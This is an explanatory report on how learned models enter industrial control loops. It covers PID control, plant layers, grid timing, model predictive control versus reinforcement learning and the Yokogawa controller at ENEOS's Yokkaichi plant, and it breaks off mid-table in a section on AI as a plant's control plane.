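# AI in industrial control loops: how it decides, how fast, and who operates the plant

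## How is a plant controlled, and where does AI enter?

Industrial control keeps a physical process, such as the flow through a water treatment works or the output of a power station, close to values that people have chosen. Operational technology (OT) is the hardware and software that does this, as distinct from office computing. Most OT runs on conventional control, meaning rules, formulas and optimisation models that engineers wrote down and can inspect. Grid operators, water utilities and manufacturers are now adding artificial intelligence (AI) in the form of models fitted to data. Many of these models forecast demand or breakdowns for a person to act on, while some send commands directly to the equipment.

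Machines were adjusting valves and generators automatically long before AI models existed. To see what AI changes about a particular decision, one has to know whether a person used to make it or a machine followed a rule that a person had written.

### One tank and its control loop

A water tank that feeds a town is an example of a controlled process. Water leaves as people use it, and a motorised valve on the inlet pipe lets more in. The operator wants the tank 60 percent full, and that target is the setpoint. A sensor measures the level, a controller compares the measurement with the setpoint and computes how far to open the valve, and the motor moves it. Then the sensor measures again, and this repeated cycle is called a control loop. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes the same arrangement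 and calls the valves, motors, breakers and switches that change the process "actuators".

The controller needs a rule for turning a level into a valve movement. A very common one is the proportional-integral formula:

u = K(e + (1/T)∫e dt)

Here e is the error, the setpoint minus the measured level, and u is how far the controller moves the valve from its resting position. The gain K sets how strongly the valve responds. The integral ∫e dt adds up the error over time, and the integral time T sets how much that accumulated error counts.

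Suppose the gain is 2, the integral time is 10 minutes, and the level drops to 56 percent and stays there for 5 minutes. The error is 4 points, so the first term immediately opens the valve by 2 × 4 = 8 points. Over the 5 minutes, the error accumulates to 4 × 5 = 20 point-minutes. Dividing by the integral time gives 2, and multiplying by the gain gives 4 more points of opening. The total is u = 2 × (4 + 20/10) = 12 points, so a valve that was 40 percent open is now 52 percent open.

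Without the integral term, the tank would never get back to 60 percent. Suppose the town's demand has risen, so the valve has to stay 8 points further open to match the outflow. With a gain of 2 and no integral term, the valve holds those 8 points only while the level is 4 points low, so the level settles at 56. The textbook chapter *PID Control* gives a short proof that the integral term removes this error. If a constant error remained, the integral would keep growing and the valve would keep moving, so the system can come to rest only when the error is zero.

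A shorter integral time closes the gap faster but makes the level swing above and below the setpoint. A higher gain also makes the level swing, and it passes more of the sensor's noise on to the valve. An engineer therefore picks K and T as a compromise. Many controllers add a third term for how fast the error is changing, which makes the proportional-integral-derivative (PID) formula. According to *PID Control*, it is by far the most common control algorithm, and early versions ran on compressed air before manufacturers moved to analogue electronics and then to digital chips. The formula does not learn, and anyone with the level readings and the two constants can repeat the calculation.

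The formula takes the 60 percent setpoint as given, though. In a conventional plant, an operator usually chooses the setpoint and types it in at a screen, perhaps raising it to 80 because a hot day is coming or lowering it to 30 so a crew can inspect the wall. NIST notes that engineers also nest loops, so that a quantity in one loop determines the setpoint of the next. A learned model can therefore enter the tank's control in two ways. It can replace the formula and compute the valve position itself, or it can leave the formula in place and supply the setpoint, taking over a decision the operator used to make.

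### The layers of a plant

A real plant has many such loops, and different types of equipment control them. A programmable logic controller (PLC) is a small industrial computer that runs one machine or cell; the tank's formula would run on one. A distributed control system (DCS) runs a whole plant on one site, with a central controller that sends setpoints to the local ones. Supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) oversees dispersed sites, such as a water company's pumping stations. In an example from NIST, a SCADA control centre polls its field sites at set intervals, such as 5 or 60 seconds, and sends new setpoints as required. DCS and SCADA belong to the supervisory layer, the systems that set targets and limits for many fast local controllers.

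Engineers often sort this equipment by the Purdue model, which runs from field devices at level 0 to business networks at levels 4 and 5. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) uses the model to show where AI might go. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote the guidance with Australia's cyber security centre and seven other agencies from North America, Europe and New Zealand. The third column of the table below adds the tank example.

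| Level | Equipment | In the tank example | AI uses listed by CISA and its partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors and actuators | Level sensor, inlet valve | Source of data for training predictive models and for spotting unusual readings |
| 1: local controllers | PLCs, remote terminal units | PLC that computes the formula | Small pre-trained models for detecting anomalies, balancing loads and keeping a known safe state |
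| 2: local supervisory | DCS, SCADA, operator screens | Screen where the operator enters 60 percent | Models that detect early signs of equipment trouble and alert operators |
| 3: site-wide supervisory | Production management systems, archives of plant data | Years of stored levels and pump readings | Predicting maintenance needs; recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5: business networks | Office systems | Budgets, work orders, billing | Language models and agents for business workflows; joint analysis of plant and office data, including threat detection |

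The agencies list both established and potential examples, so the table does not show how common each use is. Predictive models are used at levels 0 to 3, near the machinery, while large language models, which generate text in answer to a prompt, are used in the office layers and may work on data exported from the plant. In most entries, the model alerts, predicts or recommends, and the operator or maintenance planner decides whether to act. Level 1 is the main exception, since a load-balancing model inside a PLC may well act without anyone watching.

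No row describes a learned model choosing setpoints for a whole process. But the same agencies plainly expect something like this, since they warn about "active" AI that directly influences control and predict that vendors will sell more devices with AI for modifying control. Evidence of models doing this has to come from individual plants, such as the ENEOS chemical plant in Japan.

A safety instrumented system is a simple, certified system, separate from these layers, that forces a process to a safe state when a limit is crossed. On the tank, it could be a second sensor near the rim, wired to its own shut-off valve, which closes at 95 percent full whatever the main controller is doing. According to NIST, the systems are separated so that a failure of the ordinary control system does not disable the protection. Designers used to keep the two physically apart, but some modern products let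 them communicate, and a few vendors combine both in one device. Engineers choose the limits in advance as fixed numbers. CISA and its partners say that language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in OT.

### How fast each decision was already

A fault on a power grid is a useful example of how long each kind of decision takes and who or what makes it, because grid timings are well documented.

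When lightning strikes a transmission line, a protective relay detects the fault and signals a circuit breaker to cut off the damaged section. The relay operates when a monitored quantity, such as current, passes a preset limit, according to training material from PJM (2025), the grid operator for a large part of the eastern United States. IEEE's *Power Systems Protection* puts the quickest isolation of a fault at one to three cycles of the power frequency, which is about 17 to 50 milliseconds on a 60-hertz grid. T&D World's *PNM Line Fault Cleared in 25 Milliseconds with SEL Tech*, a trade-press article about one vendor's relays, describes a fault on a 109-mile line in New Mexico. The relay at one end operated in 1.56 milliseconds and the fault cleared in 24.36 milliseconds, with the breaker's movement taking up nearly all of that time.

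Losing a large generator takes longer to correct. The generators on an interconnected grid turn in step, at 60 cycles per second in North America, and this frequency falls when demand exceeds supply. NERC, the body responsible for the reliability of the North American grid, compares frequency to the water level in a utility's storage tanks in its *Balancing and Frequency Control Reference Document* (2021). In the first seconds, the spinning mass of the remaining generators gives up energy and slows the fall without any decision being made. Then the governors, which work like cruise control in a car, feed in more energy as the generators slow. They stop the fall but leave the frequency a little low, just as the tank settled at 56 percent without its integral term.

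Automatic generation control (AGC) brings the frequency back to 60 hertz. It computes how far each area of the grid is from doing its share and sends signals to raise or lower generation. In an example from NERC, an area has agreed to import 300 megawatts but is importing 310, so its generation is 10 megawatts short. The frequency is slightly high at 60.01 hertz, and the area must adjust by 50 megawatts for every 0.1 hertz of deviation, which here means producing 5 megawatts less. On balance, the area should generate 5 megawatts more. The formula is longer than the tank's, but it can also be checked by hand.

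The next step is dispatch, or deciding which generators, batteries, pumps or other units run, and at what level, to meet demand. PJM (2024) runs its real-time dispatch software every five minutes, each time for a target ten minutes ahead. The software uses a demand forecast to solve an optimisation problem that engineers specified. Historically, according to a filing by PJM (2020), the software ran a case automatically or when a dispatcher started one, and approving the case was a separate step. A plant can therefore automate the calculation without automating the step that puts the result into effect.

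| Decision | Time scale | What settled it before learned models | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protective relay trips a breaker | Milliseconds | Preset limit | T&D World, IEEE |
| Governor adjusts a generator | Milliseconds to seconds | Fixed speed-control rule | NERC |
| AGC rebalances an area | New data every 2 to 6 seconds; effect over 1 to 10 minutes | Written formula | NERC |
| Real-time dispatch | Every 5 minutes | Written optimisation model, with dispatchers able to start a run | PJM, PJM |
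| Manual adjustments by grid dispatchers | Minutes | A person's judgement | NERC |
| Bringing reserves into place | 10 minutes to hours | Plans, rules and people | NERC |
| Planned outages for maintenance | Days or weeks ahead | People planning around production | NIST |

Manual valve adjustments in a factory or waterworks belong near the dispatchers' row, but no single figure fits them. An operator can take several minutes to set the tank's inlet valve by hand because the level moves slowly, but nobody would try to control a process by hand if it swings in seconds.

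No person makes the decisions in the top three rows, even without AI. NERC describes governors as acting independently of system operators and much faster than they could. NIST explains that some processes need an automatic controller because people may be unable to act quickly or regularly enough. A learned model in a protective relay would therefore replace a preset limit rather than an operator's decision, and the question would be whether engineers could still predict and test the relay's behaviour. Grids already responded in milliseconds without AI, so any claim that AI makes this possible needs to be compared with existing automatic controls.

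AI may be too slow for some control tasks. CISA and its partners warn that AI systems may not meet the strict timing requirements of operational technology (OT), and that this matters more when the AI takes an active part in control.

Further down the table, the speed depends on how long people take to read the screen, form a view, perhaps telephone a colleague, and approve. These are the decisions where a learned model changes who decides. This is partly true of dispatch, where software already did the optimisation but people were involved in the forecasts, manual corrections and approval. Predictive maintenance means scheduling repairs by a forecast of when equipment will fail, whereas planners used to follow the calendar or wait for a breakdown. CISA and its partners give a hypothetical example in which the goal is to detect generator failures 30 days ahead. Access control means deciding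 which people, devices and programs may enter a site, connect to its network or send commands. Traditionally, guards and administrators have made these decisions or systems have applied fixed lists of permissions.

### Kinds of AI, and who acts on them

The word "AI" is a poor guide to what a plant has installed. NLR's *Generative AI for Grid Operations* (2025), a slide deck from a US energy laboratory, points out that energy systems have used AI for decades, and its list of techniques starts with expert systems, which imitate a specialist through if-then rules. CISA and its partners even count the ladder logic in a PLC, a sequence of on-off conditions, as a kind of AI that does not learn. By that definition, nearly every factory has had AI for a long time. A more useful test is whether an engineer wrote the system's response to its measurements or a training process fitted it from data.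 Three kinds of fitted system matter for controlling a plant.

A predictive model uses measurements to produce an estimate, but it does not operate any equipment by itself. For the tank, it might forecast the town's water use over the next six hours or estimate the chance that the inlet pump will fail this month.

A learned controller does the job of the proportional-integral formula, or of the operator who picks the setpoint, but it learns its response from data or by trial and error rather than having it written by an engineer. Given a level of 56 percent, it also outputs a valve position, but there may be no two constants to look up that explain why it chose that position.

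Language-model agents are programs that use a language model to choose steps and carry them out through other software. An agent could read the operators' shift notes, compare them with the pump's repair history and file a work order. Developers usually build some randomness into language models, as CISA and its partners note, so the same question can get different answers, unlike the tank's formula, which returns 12 every time.

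How much authority an AI model has in a plant depends on how its output is used, not on the kind of model. Advisory AI recommends an action for a person to take, while closed-loop AI sends its decision directly to the equipment. The demand forecast for the tank is advisory if it appears on a screen and the operator decides whether to raise the setpoint. The same forecast becomes part of a closed loop if a written rule raises the setpoint whenever expected use passes a certain figure. A learned controller can also run in an advisory role for months, displaying the valve position it would have chosen while the old formula still sets the actual position.

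ERCOT, which runs most of the Texas grid, proposes machine-learning tools that are advisory in this sense. Its *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) describes real-time decision support software that gives operators recommendations so that they can decide faster. The operators still decide, but they spend less time working out the options themselves and are presumably somewhat inclined to follow the recommendations.

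(The vocabulary is awkward here. In control engineering any feedback loop is "closed", including the tank's, which contains no AI at all. "Closed-loop AI" is narrower and refers to a learned model whose output reaches the equipment without a person carrying it there.)

Systems between advice and full autonomy differ in when a person can step in. With a human in the loop, the system waits for approval before it acts. With a human on the loop, it acts and a person can interrupt it. The second arrangement might be enough for the tank. If a model wrongly lowered the setpoint from 60 to 30 percent and the level fell by one percentage point a minute, the operator would have half an hour to notice before the tank reached the new target. A relay that operates in 1.56 milliseconds is too fast for a person to interrupt. Most decisions that learned models might take over fall between these two speeds.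 CISA and its partners advise caution with active systems because a problem can escalate before operators become aware of it.

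## How does a learned controller differ from conventional control software?

The tank's inlet valve could be controlled by the proportional-integral formula, an optimisation program that recalculates every few minutes, or a rule that a computer found by trial and error. All three turn measurements into a number between 0 and 100, and an operator watching the screen might not know which one was running. They differ in what the engineers wrote down and in how much of the valve's behaviour anyone can predict before switching the controller on.

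### Three ways to set the valve

The formula responds only to error. It contains nothing about the town's usual pattern of demand, so the valve starts opening for the evening peak only after the level has begun to fall.

Model predictive control (MPC) adds a forecast. Engineers write a model of how the process responds, an objective that scores each possible future, and constraints that every plan must satisfy. A computer then searches for the sequence of moves with the best score. Refineries and chemical plants have used MPC for decades, usually under the broader name of advanced process control (APC). In the usual arrangement, described by the Japanese control-system maker Yokogawa (2022), the program sends setpoints to the PID loops in real time, so operators don't have to choose them. On the tank, MPC could also move the valve directly.

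Suppose the program works in ten-minute steps and uses this model of the tank:

h_k = h_(k−1) + 0.2(v_k − d_k)

Here h_k is the level after step k, v_k is the valve opening during that step, and d_k is the opening that would exactly match the town's demand. Each point of opening beyond d_k adds 0.2 points of level in ten minutes. The objective to minimise could be:

J = Σ [(60 − h_k)² + 0.04(v_k − v_(k−1))²], summed over k = 1 to N

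The first term penalizes missing the setpoint, the second penalizes moving the valve, and N is the number of steps ahead the program predicts. The constraints might keep the valve between 0 and 100 percent open and the level between 20 and 90 percent.

Say the level is 56 percent and the valve is 40 percent open, which matches demand. With N = 1, the calculation is small enough to do by hand:

| Valve opening | Predicted level | Charge for missing 60 | Charge for moving | Total |
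|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 56 | 16 | 0 | 16 |
| 50 | 58 | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| 60 | 60 | 0 | 16 | 16 |

Moving the valve to 50 percent gives the lowest penalty. Opening it to 60 percent would correct the level within ten minutes, but under this objective such a large movement carries the same penalty as doing nothing. If the supply pipe could deliver only enough flow for a 48 percent opening, an engineer would add that limit as a constraint and the answer would become 48 percent.

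A working controller plans further ahead, perhaps twelve steps, or two hours. It carries out only the first move, then measures the level and solves the whole problem again, so the two-hour window keeps sliding forward. Engineers call this a receding horizon. If the model includes a demand forecast, the controller can open the valve before the evening peak.

Reinforcement learning (RL) does the optimising before the controller reaches the plant. The state is what the controller reads, such as the level, the valve position and the hour. The action is the controller's output, in this case a new valve opening. A reward scores each result, and the policy is the rule that turns states into actions. *Control-Informed Reinforcement Learning for Chemical Processes* (2024) writes the simplest kind of policy as u = π(x), where x is the state and u is the action. The best policy has the highest expected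 total reward over time. For the tank, the reward could be the negative of the MPC objective, so that opening the valve to 50 scores −8 and opening it to 60 scores −16.

Training starts with a poor policy, which would overflow a real tank many times, so the tank is simulated. The program runs the policy through simulated days and adds up the rewards. Some algorithms then adjust the policy's internal numbers in the direction that raised the total. Others estimate how much reward each action leads to in each state, and the policy picks the action with the highest estimate. After enough simulated days, the engineers copy the finished policy to the plant, where it computes an opening from the current readings without searching through possible futures.

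*Synthesizing Chemical Plant Operation Procedures* (2019) describes a small experiment on a simulated plant that makes vinyl acetate, an ingredient of glues and paints. The researchers disturbed the pressure of the plant's ethylene supply, and a learned policy took over the operator's decision about how to recover. The policy received seven sensor values and returned one number, the setpoint of a PID controller, which continued to move the valve as before. The researchers had worked out by hand which setpoint the policy should control.

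MPC and RL can therefore pursue exactly the same goal. An MPC program contains its model and its limits when it runs, and an engineer can read them. In RL, the goal and the simulator shape the policy during training but are not part of the controller that runs. *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (Bloor, Mowbray and colleagues, 2025) makes the case for RL to chemical engineers on the grounds that some processes are too complex or too random for traditional methods to handle well.

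### Yokogawa's algorithm

The best-documented learned controller in a chemical plant uses Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming (FKDPP), which extends an earlier algorithm from robotics. *Kernel dynamic policy programming* (Cui, Matsubara and Sugimoto, 2017) applied reinforcement learning to robots whose state takes many numbers to describe. Yokogawa and the Nara Institute of Science and Technology developed the industrial version in 2018 and tested it on a model of a vinyl acetate plant. In 2019 they tested it on a training rig of three connected water tanks, where it had to hold the level in the lowest tank while the rig randomly disturbed the flow.

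In factorial kernel dynamic policy programming, the "dynamic policy programming" part revises the policy gradually, with a penalty for straying far from the previous version, so that a few unlucky trials don't ruin it. The kernel measures how alike two situations are, which lets the program estimate what an action is worth at 57 percent full from what happened at 55 and 60 percent. "Factorial" means that the program splits up the actions. Ten valves with five possible positions each have 9,765,625 (5¹⁰) combinations, but a program that can treat the valves separately has only 50 options to compare.

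*Scalable reinforcement learning for plant-wide control of vinyl acetate monomer process* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2020) tested a close relative of FKDPP with a faster, approximate kernel. Two of its authors, Hiroaki Kanokogi and Takamitsu Matsubara, also appear in Yokogawa's later accounts of the technology. In a commercial plant simulator, the algorithm learned a stable policy and performed about as well as a state-of-the-art model-based controller. It was convenient that the algorithm didn't have to be given a model of the plant, although someone still had to build the simulator it trained on. RL also has its own settings, which need to be chosen carefully. *Alleviating parameter-tuning burden in reinforcement learning for large-scale process control* (Zhu, Takami and colleagues, 2022) proposed a version that keeps improving even when those settings are poor.

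Yokogawa's main selling point is that its method learns quickly. A vice president of the company writes in Chemical Processing's *Full-Scale Distillation Control Project Demonstrates Process Autonomy Using Artificial Intelligence* that it needs about 30 trials on the simulator. Donepudi, Wicmandy and colleagues, who all work for Yokogawa or its subsidiary KBC, write in *Smart control, real impact* (2025) that deep Q-networks, a better-known reinforcement learning method, need far more. But training is a small part of the job. In Chemical Processing's *AI Technology Autonomously Optimizes Complex Chemical Processes* (2025), a Yokogawa consultant estimates that a whole project takes one to two years because of the testing and validation a plant requires.

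### The butadiene column at Yokkaichi

ENEOS Materials needs very pure butadiene to make synthetic rubber in Yokkaichi, Japan. A distillation column separates the butadiene by heating a mixture of hydrocarbons, which is difficult because the butadiene and one of the by-products boil at nearly the same temperature. The heat comes from steam and from other processes' waste heat, and the supply of waste heat varies. Rain or snow can also suddenly cool the air around the column. Product quality drops when the liquid level in the column fluctuates.

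Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* (2026), an article that Yokogawa sponsored, reports that operators used to adjust two valves by hand about every 15 minutes to hold the level and use as much waste heat as possible. Much of the process was already automatic, but the plant had tried and failed to automate these two valves with its DCS and with APC. The AI replaced the operators' judgement on these valves, and the plant left the PID loops that worked well unchanged.

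The project began in August 2020, with a government subsidy, when the plant still belonged to JSR Corporation. Yokogawa and the plant's engineers built a simulator of the process, and FKDPP learned on it. They then compared the resulting policy with past operating records and live readings, and asked veteran operators whether they were satisfied with its instructions. If an action was hard to explain or the energy benefit was unclear, the team trained it again. For the next six months, the AI only proposed valve settings, and operators typed the ones they accepted into the DCS.

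On 17 January 2022 the team let the policy set the valves itself, with the plant's existing alarms and interlocks still active. It ran for 35 days, past its 30-day target, until the plant shut down for maintenance on 21 February. Control Global reports that no operator took over and that all the product met its specification.

In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a member of the plant's staff recalls several operators phoning during the 35 days to ask whether they could stop the AI, which was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of. Nobody stopped it, and the same person says the operators are now comfortable with it. A colleague thinks people can gain new know-how by watching it.

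The trial resumed after the shutdown and ran for almost a year, while the outdoor temperature varied by about 40°C. Yokogawa (2023) then announced that ENEOS Materials had formally adopted the system, and that it used 40 percent less steam than manual control. By 2026 the controller had been in routine use for more than four years. It keeps the level within 5 percent of its target, and ENEOS Materials would like to narrow that to 2 percent.

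Every one of these figures comes from Yokogawa or its customer. The length of service is probably the most convincing of them, since a plant has little reason to keep a controller for four years if it keeps spoiling the product. The steam saving is harder to interpret. A footnote in the 2023 announcement defines the baseline as the steam that the plant previously used to maintain the liquid level, so the 40 percent applies to that task and not to the factory as a whole. The comparison is also with people who adjusted two valves every quarter of an hour. Any automatic controller able to hold the column steady might have saved a good part of the steam, and the published results do not separate the benefit of learning from the benefit of automation. (In fairness, the plant had tried conventional automation first. A fresh attempt at MPC, using the same simulator and 18 months of effort, would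 have been a more informative comparison.)

### Other plants and other baselines

The same algorithm now runs at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. Yokogawa (2025) says that several FKDPP agents directly control acid gas removal, the stage that removes hydrogen sulphide and carbon dioxide from natural gas. A liquid containing amines absorbs the two gases, and steam then drives them out so the liquid can be reused. Yokogawa trained the agents on a simulator, then introduced them in three phases. Initial results were 10 to 15 percent less amine and steam, about 5 percent less electricity and far fewer manual interventions. The agents took over the decisions that operators had made through those interventions, but the announcement does not list the valves or setpoints involved or give a baseline for the savings. A detailed evaluation was still under way in October 2025, and in December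 the Yokogawa consultant said that more information would follow.

Data centres adopted learned control earlier. In 2016 Google and its AI subsidiary DeepMind reported that machine learning had cut the energy used to cool a data centre by up to 40 percent, with a system that recommended settings to the operators. By 2018 they had a system that applied the settings itself. Every five minutes, neural networks predicted how different combinations of settings would affect energy use, and the system chose the combination with the lowest predicted use that satisfied its safety constraints. Google put the average saving at around 30 percent. This design resembles MPC in that the computer searches through options at run time, but its model is learned instead of written by engineers.

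*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (2022), by Luo and colleagues at DeepMind and Google, describes a similar approach for commercial buildings. In live experiments with Trane Technologies, a supplier of building controls, the learned controller cut energy use by about 9 percent at one site and 13 percent at another, compared with the existing automatic control by written rules. These figures can't be compared directly with the 40 percent at Yokkaichi, because a cooling plant and a distillation column are too different, but smaller savings are to be expected when a learned controller replaces software that already works fairly well. These are also the developers' own results.

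Learned control became a standard commercial product in 2026. The new version of Yokogawa's main control system, CENTUM R7.02, has been on sale since 19 November and includes AI functions as standard, according to the company's Japanese announcement (2026). Until then, Yokogawa had typically put the learned policy on a separate computer that exchanged data with the DCS. Le Fil IA's *L'IA de conduite de Yokogawa devient une fonction standard de CENTUM* (2026), an article that AI agents wrote and nobody read before publication, says the policy can now run inside the field controller, next to the PID loops. If that is right, learned control has moved down to level 1 of the Purdue model.

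Some other AI systems announced in 2026 may not count as learned control. Rockwell Automation (2026) describes an "autonomous AI-application" at a maker of frozen french fries. It selects combinations of compressors, condensers and evaporators and applies them on its own, a choice that operators lacked the time to keep revisiting. Rockwell reports a 17 percent gain in energy efficiency and estimates the saving at $130,000 a year per site. However, the announcement describes a continuous ranking of equipment by efficiency, which a written formula could do, and does not mention any training. Computer Weekly's *Saudi Aramco deploys AI refinery system with Emerson* describes a system from the American supplier Emerson that combines engineering models with models fitted to plant data. According to the article, the system helps planners choose and blend feedstocks but does not control the refinery's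 equipment.

Some manufacturers have decided not to let AI close the loop for now. Arkema, a French chemical company with 155 sites, uses AI to detect faint warning signs and explore what-if scenarios. One of its technical directors says in Alliancy's *Arkema, Lesaffre et Technip Energies misent sur la donnée* (2026) that AI only makes recommendations and people make the final decision.

### What changes when the response is learned

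An engineer can read the tank controller's behaviour from its formula, which has two constants and a setpoint. With MPC, the behaviour follows from the model, the objective and the constraints. With RL, engineers write a reward and build a simulator, and the controller learns its behaviour in training. Matsubara, who helped to develop FKDPP, says in Yokogawa's 2023 announcement that the design of the reward is the key to reinforcement learning. If the engineers forget to include a penalty for moving the valve, the policy can swing it back and forth every ten minutes without losing any reward, and wear out the motor. An MPC program with the same omission could do the same thing, but it is easier to fix. An engineer can add the missing term to the MPC objective and see its effect in the next calculation, whereas the learned policy needs retraining.

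#### Checking before use

For a tank and a formula this simple, an engineer can prove that the level will settle. *Reduced-order Koopman modeling and predictive control of nonlinear processes* (2024) notes that proofs also exist for some MPC designs, even where the model does not quite match the plant. An MPC program also will not choose a plan that breaks its constraints if another plan is available, so the limits hold as far as the model is accurate. Ordinary RL gives no such assurance. Training with a heavy penalty for overflow makes overflow less likely, but nothing in the finished policy prevents it. *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control* (2025) calls hard constraints "a major challenge" in process control.

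Engineers therefore rely on testing, which also has limits. At Yokkaichi, they could feed the policy old sensor records and see which valve settings it proposed when the column had been in trouble. This exposes strange proposals, but it cannot show what effect those settings would have had, because the records contain only what happened after the operators' own moves. The engineers had to trust the simulator to predict those effects until they were ready to use the real column.

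Conventional software has this weakness too. How hard a controller is to check depends at least as much on its size as on whether someone wrote its rules by hand. Nobody tests every path through the control programs of a large refinery, and some of those programs are much harder to check than a small learned policy. If the tank's policy takes three readings with 100 possible values each, a laptop can run through all million combinations and flag any odd valve position. With the seven readings of the 2019 experiment, there would be 100 trillion combinations.

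#### Conditions that training left out

Suppose the tank's simulated days all had ordinary demand, which required valve openings between 25 and 60 percent. Then a water main bursts, and the valve must be 85 percent open to match the outflow. The proportional-integral formula would keep opening the valve until the level recovered or the valve reached its stop.

The learned policy also produces a number, as it does for any set of readings, but no training run tested that number against a burst main. The policy might open the valve fully, or it might level off at 65 percent, a little above the highest opening that ever earned a good score. In that case the valve would be 20 points short, the tank would lose 4 points of level every ten minutes, and it would run dry in two and a half hours. The controller would raise no alarm by itself, because the software would be running without error.

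The formula's response may also be wrong. The water company might prefer to close the valve rather than pour more water into a flooded street. But an engineer could have predicted what the formula would do without running it, and could have written an exception for burst mains.

It is hard to tell from the published cases how often this matters in practice. Yokogawa says its AI can handle unfamiliar situations "to a certain extent". The Yokkaichi controller coped with a 40°C range of temperatures and daily changes in the feedstock, which is a serious test of ordinary variation. However, the Yokogawa consultant mentions outdoor temperature was among the controller's inputs, so the developers had prepared for changing weather. The results are much weaker evidence of how the controller would handle an event that nobody put into the simulator.

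#### Drift

Plants also change gradually. Suppose scale builds up in the tank's inlet pipe, so the valve must be 48 percent open to meet a demand that used to need 40 percent. The integral term in the formula makes up the difference without anyone noticing. A learned policy whose only inputs are the level and the hour has no memory of past error. If it has learned to open the valve 2 points further for each point of missing level, the level will settle at 56 percent, as it did under the formula without its integral term. Adding the accumulated error to the inputs would help, but the engineers have to think of that before training.

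Model drift has long been a complaint about MPC too. MPC needs a good model, as Zhu and colleagues noted in 2022, and engineers have to refit it when performance declines. Offset-free MPC, for example, reduces the problem by estimating the persistent gap between its predictions and the measurements and correcting for it, much as the integral term does.

Yokogawa argues that FKDPP needs less of this upkeep and cites Yokkaichi as evidence, but its accounts do not fully agree. The Yokogawa announcement of 2023 says that the same AI model could stay in use after the plant was modified during a maintenance shutdown, and Donepudi and colleagues say that it resumed without retraining. The later Yokogawa case study says that a new version with higher stability began operating in April 2022, after the shutdown that ended the 35-day run. The accounts may refer to different shutdowns. The plant and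 Yokogawa kept a learned controller working for four years, but it is unclear how much revision that took.

#### Explaining one move

When the tank's formula opens the valve by 12 points, the operator can see that 8 came from the present error and 4 from the accumulated error. An MPC program can show the alternatives it rejected, their scores, and which constraint limited its choice. A learned policy makes a given move because training left it with numbers that produce that output for those readings. An engineer can learn more by changing one reading at a time and watching the output. This shows which readings the policy is sensitive to, but not whether the move was wise.

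Yokogawa lists "explainable operation" among the benefits of FKDPP, and the team at Yokkaichi sent the policy back for training when they could not make sense of its behaviour. The telephone calls suggest that operators on shift still met moves they could not explain. Large optimisation programs can also baffle their users, because a plan may depend on hundreds of interacting constraints. A specialist with enough time can usually trace the reason for such a plan, but there may be no reason of that kind to find in a learned policy.

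#### Updates

An engineer who raises the formula's gain from 2 to 2.5 knows that the immediate response to a 4-point error will rise from 8 points to 10. The effects of retraining a policy are harder to predict. New training runs aimed at the burst main could also change what the valve does on a quiet night, so the engineers have to repeat the old tests as well as run the new ones. A patch to any complicated program can also break something that used to work, but a developer can list the lines that changed and reason about what they affect, while retraining may change every number in the policy at once.

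In the procedure that Donepudi and colleagues and Yokogawa describe, the FKDPP policy learns on a simulator, engineers test it, and the plant installs the finished version. This is more cautious than Donepudi and colleagues' comparison of FKDPP to an engineer who never sleeps and is "constantly learning", which suggests a controller that rewrites itself while it runs. The staff at Yokkaichi were building a new model when Yokogawa interviewed them, and said they could return to the current one if the new one did not work, which is how plants normally handle software versions. If a controller kept learning on the live column, its policy would change after testing, and the test results would no longer apply to it.

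### What a language-model agent adds

The learned controllers at Yokkaichi and Fadhili have a fixed list of inputs and outputs. They can only return valve positions or setpoints, however strange the computation behind them. Yokogawa calls the Fadhili controllers "agents", the normal term in reinforcement learning, but they are not language models. An agent built on a language model has a much less narrowly defined task.

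An agent told to "get the tank ready for Thursday's inspection" might read the maintenance calendar, look up the demand forecast, work out when to start lowering the level, file a work order and propose a setpoint of 30 percent. On a second run it might change the order, skip the forecast or propose 25 percent. Even with the model's built-in randomness switched off, a slightly different wording of the request can lead to a different plan. Engineers can freeze a learned valve policy so that the same readings always give the same output, and earlier test results then still hold.

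What an agent can affect depends on its tools, the other programs it may call. If it can only read the calendar and write a draft, a bad plan wastes a few minutes of someone's time. If it can also change the setpoint, the same plan can drain the tank. A conventional script calls other programs in a sequence that a programmer wrote beforehand, but an agent chooses the sequence as it goes, so a tester cannot try every combination, as they could with the valve policy's three readings. "Ready for inspection" also has no reward formula, so someone has to judge each result, and two supervisors might disagree.

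Suppliers have so far given such systems mostly office and advisory work. In December 2026 Emerson (2026) announced an agent that operates its process-simulation and refinery-planning software at a user's direction. An engineer can ask it why a simulation fails to converge, and a planner can have it draw up a plan or evaluate a disruption. Emerson's AI agents for power and water plants work closer to the equipment. When the start-up of a steam turbine stalls, one of them is supposed to find the cause and recommend a remedy within seconds, a task that could previously take hours. Emerson (2026) says that operators always remain in command. The agent does most of the diagnosis, and the operator still decides whether to act on it but spends less time looking at the turbine's readings than before.

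## What does it mean to call AI the control plane of a plant?

"Control plane" is a term from computer networking for the part of a system that decides what the working parts should do. In a plant, one learned model might choose a tank's setpoint, another might schedule the inlet pump for repair, and a third might decide whose laptop can connect to the PLC. All three would work above the equipment that moves the water. The comparison helps in judging how far one mistake can spread, but it makes a plant's local controllers sound more passive than they are.

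### Routes and packets

Data crosses a computer network in small units called packets. When a packet reaches a switch, the switch's data plane, also called the forwarding plane, looks up the destination in a table and sends the packet out through the listed port. The control plane fills in that table. It finds out which routes exist, chooses among them and picks new ones when a link breaks. *Software-Defined Networking (SDN)* (Haleplidis, Pentikousis and colleagues, 2015) defines the control plane as the functions that tell one or more devices how to process and forward packets.

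Traditionally, each router contained both planes, and the routers worked out routes by exchanging messages with one another. Software-defined networking moves the control plane into a separate program that can rewrite the tables of many switches. An AI control plane for a plant would follow this newer pattern, with one program issuing instructions and many simpler devices carrying them out. The instructions would be setpoints, schedules and permissions:

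| Instruction | On the tank | What carries it out | Who or what decided before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setpoint | Hold 60 percent tonight | The PLC, using the proportional-integral formula | An operator |
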